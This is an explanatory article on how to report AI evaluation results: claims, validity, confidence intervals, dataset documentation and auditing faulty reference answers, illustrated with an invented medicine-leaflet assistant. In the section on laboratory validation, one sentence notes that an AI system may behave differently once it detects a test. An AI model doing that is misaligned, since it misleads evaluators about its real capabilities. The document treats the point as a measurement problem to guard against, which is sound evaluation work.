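# Reporting an AI evaluation result: dataset, metric, threshold, confidence interval, and independent review of the method

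## What an evaluation result is and what a bare score leaves out

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores what it does. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, conversations with a simulated customer, or requests that a safe system should refuse. The public usually sees the result as one number, such as the percentage of correct answers. Developers, buyers and regulators use such numbers when deciding whether to release, buy or restrict a system. A usable result includes the number and enough information for someone else to work out what it means.

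Researchers use the terms "evaluation" and "benchmark" inconsistently. Many call a single evaluation a "benchmark". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces that word to land surveying, where a groove in a surface gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks. It warns that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. The narrower sense of "evaluation" is more useful for reporting because it ties the word to particular tasks and a particular score.

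### From answers to a score

An evaluation dataset consists of items, which are individual questions or tasks, and any reference answers. The system responds to each item, and a grader decides whether the response counts as correct. The grader can be a person, a program that compares the response with the reference answer, or a second language model following written instructions. A metric then combines the item results into the reported number. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items the system got right.

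*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, which requires an answer to agree with the reference. Language models graded at least some answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and people did so in 13.0%. The paper uses GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics word problems, to illustrate how the parts of a benchmark fit together. The problems are the items, exact match is the scoring rule, and multi-step mathematical reasoning is the construct, which is the ability or behaviour that an evaluation is meant to capture. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so the score on the word problems stands in for it.

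In this invented example, a buyer wants an assistant that answers questions about the printed leaflets that come with medicines. The evaluation asks five questions about each of 80 leaflets, for a total of 400 items. A second language model grades the answers and marks 332 of them correct, or 83%. The buyer requires at least 80%, or 320 correct answers. This is the threshold, the value at which a score changes a decision. The result reported to the buyer is "83%, passed".

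The leaflet test is one evaluation. If the buyer also commissioned a test of whether the assistant declines to diagnose illnesses, and another of how it handles misspelled drug names, the three tests would form an evaluation suite. A risk assessment is wider than any suite because much of the information it needs does not come from test scores. For the leaflet assistant, it would have to cover who will use the product, whether a pharmacist sees the answers first, how much harm a wrong dose could do, and what happens when someone reports a mistake. Educational testing has long distinguished between these levels. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) in the United States defines a battery as a set of tests usually given as a unit, and an assessment as a systematic way of obtaining information "from tests and other sources". A score of 83% on the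 leaflet questions could be sound even if the product were too dangerous to sell, and the product could be safe enough to sell even if the score were unsound.

### Validity, reliability and two kinds of error

Four terms from measurement science come up whenever people argue about a score.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. NCME applies the term to the interpretation of scores, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. Four hundred questions that require the assistant to copy a dose from a table may support a claim about finding facts in a leaflet, but they provide little evidence for a claim about advising a patient who takes three drugs at once.

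Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Researchers found that it was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the positive training images contained drains. When they removed those images, performance fell by more than 20%. The high score was real, but it was not evidence that the classifier could find an untreated collapsed lung, which is presumably what a hospital would want it for.

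Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If the assistant scores 83% on Monday and 71% on Tuesday with the same questions and settings, the measurement is unreliable. The X-ray classifier could have given identical results every day, so a reliable measurement is not necessarily valid.

An average can also hide different kinds of inconsistency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in its *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluations. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one made of word problems about small tables and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. On the logic problems, they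 were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. This difference matters to a buyer, who can hope to identify a class of leaflet questions that the assistant regularly gets wrong and send those to a pharmacist. The buyer can't do this if the errors fall on different questions with each attempt.

The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the official vocabulary of metrology, defines random error as the part of a measurement's error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. The leaflet evaluation has some random error if its 400 questions are, by chance, a little easier than leaflet questions in general. Using more questions, or more attempts at each one, usually reduces this error.

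The JCGM defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Suppose the grading model accepts any answer that names the right drug, even when the dose is wrong. Every run will then score too high, and adding ten thousand questions would only make the inflated score look more precise. The only remedy is to find the cause and correct for it, which requires someone to examine the grader's decisions.

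### What the buyer cannot tell from "83%, passed"

With these terms in hand, it is possible to list what the buyer in the example does not know.

- Which questions the assistant answered. The 80 leaflets might cover the drugs that the buyer's customers actually take, or they might be the 80 that were easiest to download. The questions might be old enough and public enough for the assistant to have met them in training.
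- Which version of the assistant produced the answers, and under what settings. Developers update their systems often. Results also depend on the instructions that the system receives, on whether it has the leaflet text in front of it, and on settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words.
- How good the grader is. The score clears the threshold by 12 answers. If the grading model wrongly accepted 13 answers and made no mistakes in the other direction, the true count is 319, or 79.75%, and the assistant failed.
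- How much of the score is chance. Canada's innovation department gives a similar case in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*: for 83 correct answers out of 100, a 95% confidence interval, the usual way of expressing this uncertainty, runs from 74% to 89%. Four hundred questions would normally give a narrower range, but the buyer's threshold is only three points below the score.
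- Who chose 80%, when, and for what reason. The figure could come from a study of how often pharmacists err. It could also come from a salesperson who had already seen the 83%.
- Who ran the evaluation, and whether anyone without a stake in the sale checked how it was done. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can consider possible bias.

NIST separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. The leaflet buyer surely wants the generalized figure, since customers will ask questions beyond the 400 in the test.

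Real published results have these gaps too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked what information came with each. They looked for the few settings needed to rerun the test, such as temperature and maximum answer length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had published results. The outside reports included 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' own reports included none.

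The same study found that 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, so readers usually have no other score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% cut-off in 94 of 181 cases. Part of that disagreement may be chance, because the cut-off ignores sampling error, but it is still a reason to be wary of relying on a single report.

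More caution is needed with the study's most dramatic figure, that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation Reuel and colleagues looked for. They had matched descriptive records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, which probably pulls the median down, and some of the missing details may be in papers their software did not read. The finding about missing settings has a similar weakness, though settings that can be found only by searching scattered documents are not much help to a buyer.

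Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation describe a more basic problem, that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

### How documentation formats developed

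Attempts to fix this began with datasets. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They proposed a list of questions for the makers of a dataset to answer: why they created it, what it contains and how they collected it. They noted that a datasheet does not prove that a dataset measures what it should. Later that year, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a companion record of one or two pages for trained models, with entries for metrics, decision thresholds and evaluation data. Over the following years researchers designed further formats for benchmarks, audits and evaluation runs. Florian Bordes and colleagues' *Eval Factsheets* (2025) argued that datasets and models had standard documentation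 but evaluation methods still did not. Government bodies followed in 2026. In January NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments on a draft about automated benchmark evaluations (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The international network published its guidance in July. In August NIST (2026) invited comments on a second draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations.

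### Who relies on the results

Developers are the first to use evaluation results. They run evaluations during development to see whether a change has helped, and again before release. They also advertise with the scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Developers therefore have reasons to want a high score that are unrelated to learning how good the system is.

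Buyers rely mostly on evaluation results that others produced. NIST lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators (who build a model into a larger product) among the users of evaluation reports. The US government is also a buyer, and NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

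A score can have legal consequences. Eriksson and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust. They also help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society or market.

These readers need different things from a report. A developer comparing two versions of the leaflet assistant mainly needs to know whether the difference between them is larger than chance, and an error that affects both versions equally may do little harm to the comparison. The buyer is comparing a single score with a fixed requirement, so the same error could reverse the decision. A regulator may care less about the average than about the worst of the 68 answers that the grader marked wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model, including those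 who never chose it, could use its documentation to understand it and seek a remedy. For the leaflet assistant, that would be a patient who took the wrong dose and needed to find out whether anyone had tested the assistant on questions about doses.

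## Stating the claim and showing that the method measures it

The seller in the leaflet example reported "83%, passed" without saying what the 83% was evidence of. A customer could read it as a promise about doses and a pharmacist as a promise about drug interactions, and neither could show that the seller had said anything false. An evaluator therefore starts with the claim, then chooses the tasks and the score to fit it.

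NCME's definition ties validity to the interpretation of a score, and Samuel Messick (1995) explained why in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. A score depends on who takes the test and under what conditions, as well as on the questions, so a conclusion that holds for one group can fail for another. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) had already called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", and new findings can strengthen or undermine it.

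The evidence supporting the leaflet test might be good enough when the assistant's users are adults asking about their own prescriptions. If the buyer then offers the assistant to parents asking about young children, they need new evidence, even though the test questions are the same.

Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a working procedure. Whoever proposes an interpretation writes out the steps that lead from the answers to the conclusion, including the assumptions, then looks for evidence on the steps most likely to fail.

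### From the claim to the conclusion

A usable claim for the leaflet assistant would be "When a customer asks a question in English about a medicine that the buyer sells, and the printed leaflet answers it, the assistant answers correctly at least 80% of the time." This claim doesn't cover diagnosis, advice on combining medicines, or any question that the leaflet doesn't answer. The report should state these exclusions, because readers will otherwise make their own assumptions.

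The further a claim goes beyond the score, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) illustrates this with an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From the same score, one might conclude that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert. The second conclusion goes much further beyond the score.

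The next step is to define the construct, the ability under test. If a customer writes "can I have a drink with these?", the evaluator has to decide whether that ability includes working out that "drink" means alcohol. For this buyer it surely does, since customers write like that. In a similar example Messick gives from schools, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may distort scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power".

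For the tasks, the main evidence is expert review of coverage, in which pharmacists read the definition, go through the 400 questions and note what is missing. Messick describes two ways tasks can fail to match a construct. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow, as the leaflet test would be if it had no questions about missed doses. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also depend on something outside the construct. This can lower scores, for example if the grader rejects "two tablets" because the reference answer is "2 tablets", or raise them, for example if the questions copy the leaflet's wording so closely that matching words is enough to find the answer. A single test can have all of these faults.

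Comparing a score with other scores gives evidence of what it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, the opening chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026), explains these checks using two sets of mathematics problems. Models that do well on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, should also do well on MATH, a set of competition problems. This is called convergent evidence. If mathematical reasoning is a distinct ability, GSM8K scores should also follow MATH scores more closely than they follow scores on tests of common sense, which is called discriminant evidence. The leaflet evaluator could make the same comparisons with another test of finding facts in medical documents and with a test of sports knowledge. Both comparisons need scores from many assistants, because each assistant supplies only one pair of scores.

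The last step, from the score to the conclusion about customers, needs evidence that the score predicts an outcome people care about and that performance carries over from test conditions to real ones.

### Would the score hold for real patients?

The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives an example similar to the leaflet one. A model scores 95% on medical questions taken from textbooks, but questions in a clinic are messier and may leave out information the model needs. The score is of little use to the clinic if it does not predict performance there.

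To check the leaflet score, the buyer could take a random sample of customers' questions over several weeks, so that nobody picks the interesting ones. The buyer would put them to the assistant using the same version and settings as in the test. Two pharmacists, working separately and without knowing the test score, would then check each answer against the leaflet.

Even if the grader made no mistakes, the assistant could be less accurate at the pharmacy than on the test. Suppose 360 of the 400 test questions require a single fact, and the assistant got 312 of them right, or 86.7%. The other 40 require combining two parts of the leaflet, such as the dose table and a warning about kidney disease, and the assistant got 20 right, or 50%, for the reported total of 332. If 40% of customers' questions require combining parts of the leaflet, the expected accuracy is 0.6 × 86.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 72%,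 below the buyer's 80% threshold.

This calculation corrects only for the mix of questions, but customers also misspell names and forget to mention that they have two packets of different strengths. If the pharmacists found 64% correct instead of the predicted 72%, the remaining gap would come from differences like these or from chance.

Testing one assistant both on the leaflet test and with customers shows only whether the test score is too high for that product. To show that the test predicts performance in general, the buyer would have to try several assistants of different quality in both settings and see whether those with higher test scores also did better with customers. Few buyers will pay for that, but checking one assistant is affordable. A pilot in which a pharmacist approves each answer before the customer sees it would supply the data at little risk.

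The wording of the claim also determines what the study has to measure. If the claim is that the model "answers correctly", a pharmacist has to judge its answers. Claiming that "patients take the right dose" would require evidence about patients, because they can misread a correct answer. The researchers would at least have to ask patients to explain in their own words what they were going to do.

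### How testing laboratories validate a method

Laboratories that test physical things have an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which sets out what a competent testing or calibration laboratory must do. A laboratory that adopts a standard method must verify that it can carry the method out properly. If it develops its own method, or uses a standard one outside its intended scope, it must validate the method, which means showing that the method is good enough for the intended use. By this rule, a buyer who used a public benchmark of medical exam questions to support a claim about leaflets would have to validate the benchmark for that use, however well known it was.

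The table lists each property that a laboratory measuring the paracetamol in tablets would check, with its nearest equivalent in AI evaluation.

| Property | In the laboratory | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Trueness: how close the average of many measurements comes to a reference value | Measure a reference sample with a certified paracetamol content | Run the grader on answers that experts have already marked |
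| Repeatability: agreement under the same conditions over a short time | The same analyst measures the same sample several times | Put the same questions to the same version several times |
| Reproducibility: agreement between different people, places and equipment | A second laboratory measures the sample | A second evaluator runs the test with its own prompts and code |
| Robustness: resistance to small changes in procedure | Vary the temperature or solvent slightly | Reword the questions or change the order of answer options |
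| Fitness for purpose: whether the errors are small enough for the decision | Compare the error with the permitted range of paracetamol | Compare the error with the three points between the score and the threshold |

The parallel is weakest for trueness. Chemists can test a method on a reference sample certified to contain a known amount of paracetamol, but no institute can supply a language model with a certified level of reasoning ability. An evaluator can use answers marked by experts to check that the grader works, but has to rely on the kinds of evidence that educational testers use to show that the questions measure the right thing.

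Unlike a tablet, an AI system may also have learned about the test method in advance, or may act differently because it has detected a test. AI systems change faster than tablets too. A method that works on this year's paracetamol tablets will very probably work on next year's, but a new model may reach its answers in a way that makes the old evidence for the method irrelevant.

### How often researchers supply the evidence

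The review by Bean and colleagues is the best available evidence on how often benchmark makers do this. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, screened the abstracts and left 522 papers. Twenty-nine specialists then read those and kept 445.

One reviewer coded each paper with a questionnaire about its target phenomenon, tasks, scoring and claims. A second person sorted the responses into fixed categories, and the first reviewer checked the result. To test the coding, the team reviewed 46 papers twice. Agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only moderate, so differences of a few percentage points in the results mean little.

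| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose all items for convenience | 12.3% |
| Chose some items for convenience | a further 27.0% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
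| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The figure for definitions makes the field look better than it is, because reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Only about 41% of all benchmarks therefore have a widely agreed definition. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a popular account by the same researchers, says that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. This is less precise than the review itself, which found that 21.8% gave no definition at all.

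Convenience sampling means using whatever items are easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a score on them would be a poor guide to performance on larger numbers. If the leaflet evaluator downloaded the 80 shortest leaflets, the score would likewise be a poor guide to performance on longer ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

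The paper makes eight recommendations. Applied to the leaflet test, they come to roughly this:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what it excludes, and measure its components separately. Single-fact questions and combining questions would get their own scores.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If answers must follow a strict format, test separately whether the assistant can follow it, or allow another attempt.
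3. Build a representative dataset, preferably by random or stratified sampling, and include reworded versions of some questions.
4. If the questions come from an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and what has changed.
5. Prepare for contamination by holding some questions back.
6. Use statistics when comparing systems, and report the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Study the wrong answers to see whether they come from failures to read the leaflet or from something else.
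8. Justify the whole line of reasoning, from the definition through the tasks and metric to the claim.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K as a worked example. They conclude that the benchmark is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, though contamination has probably raised scores over time and its makers did no error analysis. They are less comfortable with reading the score as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

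The review covers only conference papers, so its percentages don't describe the tests that AI companies write and release without peer review. The automatic screening may also have wrongly discarded some papers. Neither problem makes it likely that good practice is common.

### Choosing an existing evaluation

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that turns many of these recommendations into instructions for third-party evaluators, organisations that test systems they did not build. Several of its points match the checklist in Bean and colleagues' paper almost word for word, so the two documents are not independent support for the same advice.

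The network tells evaluators to do three things before running an evaluation. They should decide its purpose, such as comparing models or assessing the risk that criminals will misuse one. They should define the construct, including its scope and components. They should then explain why the chosen tasks and metric suit that definition, compare the evaluation with similar ones, and discuss its limitations.

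Next, evaluators survey the available benchmarks. For each one, they record what its makers say it measures and whether the evidence supports that claim, and they read the items themselves where possible. They also record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, has a conceptual connection to it, or predicts an outcome of interest. A medical licensing exam has only a conceptual connection to leaflet questions, so the evaluator would need evidence from pharmacists or customers to justify using it. Evaluators also check the difficulty, because a test can't distinguish between good systems if they all score near the maximum. Finally, they consider the number and variety of items, the risk of contamination, and the cost.

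The guidance warns that evaluators who decide to grade by machine tend to drift towards testing whatever a machine can grade. A program can easily check whether the assistant gave the right dose. It is harder to check whether a worried 80-year-old would understand the answer, and that may matter as much.

The guidance gives evaluators a good deal of help with choosing tasks. It does not cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret results, so it offers little help in drawing conclusions from scores.

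### When every score rises together

Convergent evidence is easier to find among language models than it should be. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026), who co-wrote the 445-benchmark review, examined the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks. The tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection its makers chose because earlier models had done no better on them than the average human rater.

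Similar tasks ranked the models in much the same order. Two that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the average for all pairs of tasks was 0.64. Larger models tend to do better at most things, and when Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could explain, the average was still 0.48.

If the leaflet test correlated at 0.65 with another test of medical reading, this would be weak evidence that both measure medical reading, because pairs of Kearns's tasks correlated about that well on average. The evaluator would have to show that the leaflet test's correlation with unrelated tests was clearly lower. Even then, the format could explain some of the agreement. All 19 of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice and scored the same way, so skill at multiple choice would raise every score.

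Kearns then tried to recover the abilities behind the scores. The usual tool is a latent factor model, whose simplest form is x = Lf + e. Here x is a model's list of task scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L contains the loadings (how strongly each task depends on each ability), and e is error, including variation specific to individual tasks. If two tasks measure the same ability, both should have high loadings on it, and an unrelated task should have a lower one.

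With this standard model, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was moderately related to model size. Such a factor may largely reflect size. Kearns's alternative, the "structured capabilities model", treats size as an influence on the abilities and replaces the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. Two large factors then replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller factor explained 14%.

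The S-shaped curve seems to explain most of the result, which Kearns attributes to handling size and ability separately. In the thesis's own results, a version with the curve but without model size produced nearly the same split: 41%, 37% and 14%.

Kearns tested whether the recovered abilities could predict scores on a task that the model had not seen. The method's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method that also extracts abilities from benchmark scores and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The advantage over the earlier method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. The sample may also contain less information than its size suggests, because Kearns kept every model with complete results. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, using the same leaderboard, cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant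 ones. The thesis usefully shows how to look for discriminant evidence, but evaluators could not yet use its ability estimates for certification.

### The objection that nobody can define "reasoning"

Some critics doubt that better methods can help when the construct is as broad as "reasoning". In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 position paper, Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that any dataset is finite and specific, so it can't represent general ability at "language understanding". They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to display everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold a few odd categories, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

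The objection also has a mathematical form. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes four tests, two for each of two abilities, whose scores all rise together. One theory is that the two abilities are separate but related. Another is that a single general ability affects all four tests, alongside narrower abilities. Both theories can imply exactly the same correlations, so collecting more scores of the same kind cannot show which is correct. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. By that definition, no test of reasoning is valid if there is no single thing called reasoning. Shepard (2016), defending the broader view against this simpler one, replied that validation is essentially theory testing and that nobody should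 be surprised when it is complicated.

Researchers have not settled whether human concepts such as reasoning apply to AI systems at all. They debated the question at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, and some of the organisers have started a shared vocabulary of AI constructs.

In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks but argues that they drove so much progress because they ranked models well. Models that did better on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, generally did better on other image datasets too. When researchers built a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. However, the accuracy figures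 did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

Hardt rightly does not extend this finding to today's language models. Developers train them on different and largely unknown data, so a worse model may rank higher because its training happened to include more practice for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Adding weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can also change the order of the leaders, a problem that voting systems share. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt published in October, summarises his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

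Even stable rankings would not be enough for the leaflet buyer. A ranking could show which of three assistants is best, but all three might score below 80%. The buyer needs the absolute score, which failed to carry over even in the ImageNet years. This makes it more important to test the assistants directly on customers' questions, since a good position on a medical leaderboard cannot replace that test.

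The objection about "reasoning" applies less to the buyer's claim, which is only about the share of correct answers to a describable set of questions. Pharmacists can check every answer against a printed page. Raji and colleagues object to presenting benchmarks as measures of general ability, but they don't deny that benchmarks are useful. Many evaluators could avoid the dispute by making the narrower claim, often without leaving out anything their readers need.

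Evaluators who need the abstract word can still make it more precise. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends breaking reasoning into measurable components. Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what does not count, such as repeating memorised answers. AI researchers can also change how a system learns and see what happens to the scores, which psychologists can rarely do. If extra training on only the names of medicines raised a "medical reasoning" score by ten points, much of what the test measures would be vocabulary.

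Regulators are less able to narrow their claims. As Kearns points out, benchmarks help to decide which models get the systemic-risk label under the European Union's AI Act, and that label depends on whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Unlike the buyer, who can list the questions that customers ask about 80 leaflets, a regulator cannot list every task that phrase covers, and so has to argue from narrow results to a broad ability. A developer who dislikes the conclusion can dispute every step of that argument.

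## Describing and checking the dataset

The buyer's claim is about the questions customers ask, but the evidence is 400 questions that somebody else chose. The datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed cover a dataset's whole history. A report on a single score can include less. The record for the leaflet test could look like this.

| Entry | Leaflet test | Why it matters for reading the 83% |
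|---|---|---|
| Source | Leaflets from manufacturers' websites | If a manufacturer has since changed a leaflet, the reference answers may be out of date |
| Authors | Two pharmacists who work for the seller | They may have favoured questions the assistant handles well, even without meaning to |
| Date | June 2026 | A model trained after that date could have seen the questions |
| Version | 1.1, which corrects six answers in 1.0 | Scores on 1.0 and 1.1 are not strictly comparable |
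| Languages | English only | The score is no evidence about customers who write in Polish |
| Sampling method | Random draw from the 1,200 leaflets for medicines the buyer stocks; the authors made up the questions | The leaflets represent the stock, but the questions may not represent what customers ask |
| Number of items | 400 | A smaller test would leave more to chance |
| Grouping | Five questions per leaflet | One confusing leaflet can cost five answers, which adds to the uncertainty |
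| Subset used | All 400 | A score on only the single-fact questions would be higher |
| Exclusions | Three unreadable leaflets, with random replacements | Dropping difficult leaflets would raise the score |
| Public or private | Private; the seller holds the questions and answers | Strangers cannot leak them, but the seller could train on them |

Two results can look comparable when they are not if the dataset's version and subset are not reported. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of very hard academic questions of the same name, at first described 3,000 questions. The public set now has 2,500. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a 2026 journal article about the exam, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium list DeepSeek R1 alongside models tested on all the questions, with a note that R1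 answered only the text questions because it cannot read images.

Small exclusions can matter too. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI says it runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which test whether a model can repair real software. Suppose a model solves 400 of the full 500, or 80%. If it failed all 16 excluded tasks, its score on the 484 would be 82.6%, and if it solved them all, 79.3%. Leading models often differ by less than the gap between those two scores.

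### Choosing items from a defined population

An evaluator samples from a defined population by deciding which tasks the claim covers, listing them, and choosing the test tasks from that list at random. The leaflet seller could do this because the buyer has a stock list. Random selection lets the evaluator calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the full list. This calculation does not work for a convenience sample, because nobody knows how the items that were easy to get differ from the rest.

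The evaluator also has to choose the right population to sample from. Drawing leaflets at random from the stock list gives a rare eye ointment the same chance as ibuprofen, although customers may ask about ibuprofen a thousand times as often. Drawing leaflets in proportion to sales would be better, and drawing from a log of customers' questions would be better still. Even with randomly drawn leaflets, the test questions may not represent what customers ask, because the seller's pharmacists made them up.

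Makers of hard benchmarks often select questions because current models fail them. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, who were competing for $500,000 in prizes, made more than 70,000 attempts to write such questions. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which human reviewers cut to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that this design partly caused the low scores at launch. A model that scores 25% on such a set may correctly answer a far larger share of ordinary academic questions.

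This kind of filter also raises the proportion of faulty questions. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of those sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the remaining set (50 out of 240). Reviewers then have to find them among questions that few people can answer.

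### How to audit the items

If 20 of the leaflet test's 400 reference answers (5%) are wrong, an assistant that answered every question correctly would get 380 marks, or 95%.

For an imperfect assistant the effect can go either way. Let e be the share of items with wrong reference answers, a the assistant's accuracy on the sound items, and m the share of faulty items on which it gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Then

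score = a(1 − e) + m·e

If the score is 83% and e is 5%, a is 87.4% when the assistant never matches the wrong answers (m = 0) and 82.1% when it always matches them (m = 1). The second case could happen because many teams have a language model draft the reference answers, and a similar model may misread the same leaflet in the same way.

The buyer could find the faulty items by giving the questions and leaflets to two pharmacists who had no part in writing them. Working alone, each pharmacist answers the questions without seeing the reference answers, because a tired reviewer who sees "twice daily" will tend to find it in the leaflet. A third pharmacist then looks at every disagreement, hears from the question's author, and sorts the item into one of four groups: sound, wrong reference answer, ambiguous, or impossible to answer from the leaflet.

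Two pharmacists could check 400 leaflet questions in a few days. With 20,000 items, the evaluator can check a random sample to estimate the error rate, and also check every item that several strong models get "wrong" in the same way. The second check finds errors efficiently, but it can't find a wrong reference answer that the models happen to agree with. An evaluator who uses only that check will mostly find errors that lowered the scores, and correcting them will make every model look better.

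The report should give the score before and after corrections, with the number of items repaired or dropped. It should also state how many reviewers had to agree that an item was faulty, because that rule can change the result greatly.

### Humanity's Last Exam

A later version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) states that reviewers of the exam's questions did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Its agent looked for published evidence on each official answer, and independent experts took part in the evaluation, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported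 about 50%, and the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's article *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, which the models understandably did not give. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that geochemists don't count it as terrestrial matter.

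Before release, the dataset's makers had audited two samples by recruiting students from leading American universities to solve the questions in full, and they put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set. (Each sample had 200 questions according to the journal article and 300 according to the preprint.) After FutureHouse's criticism, they ran a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement of about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

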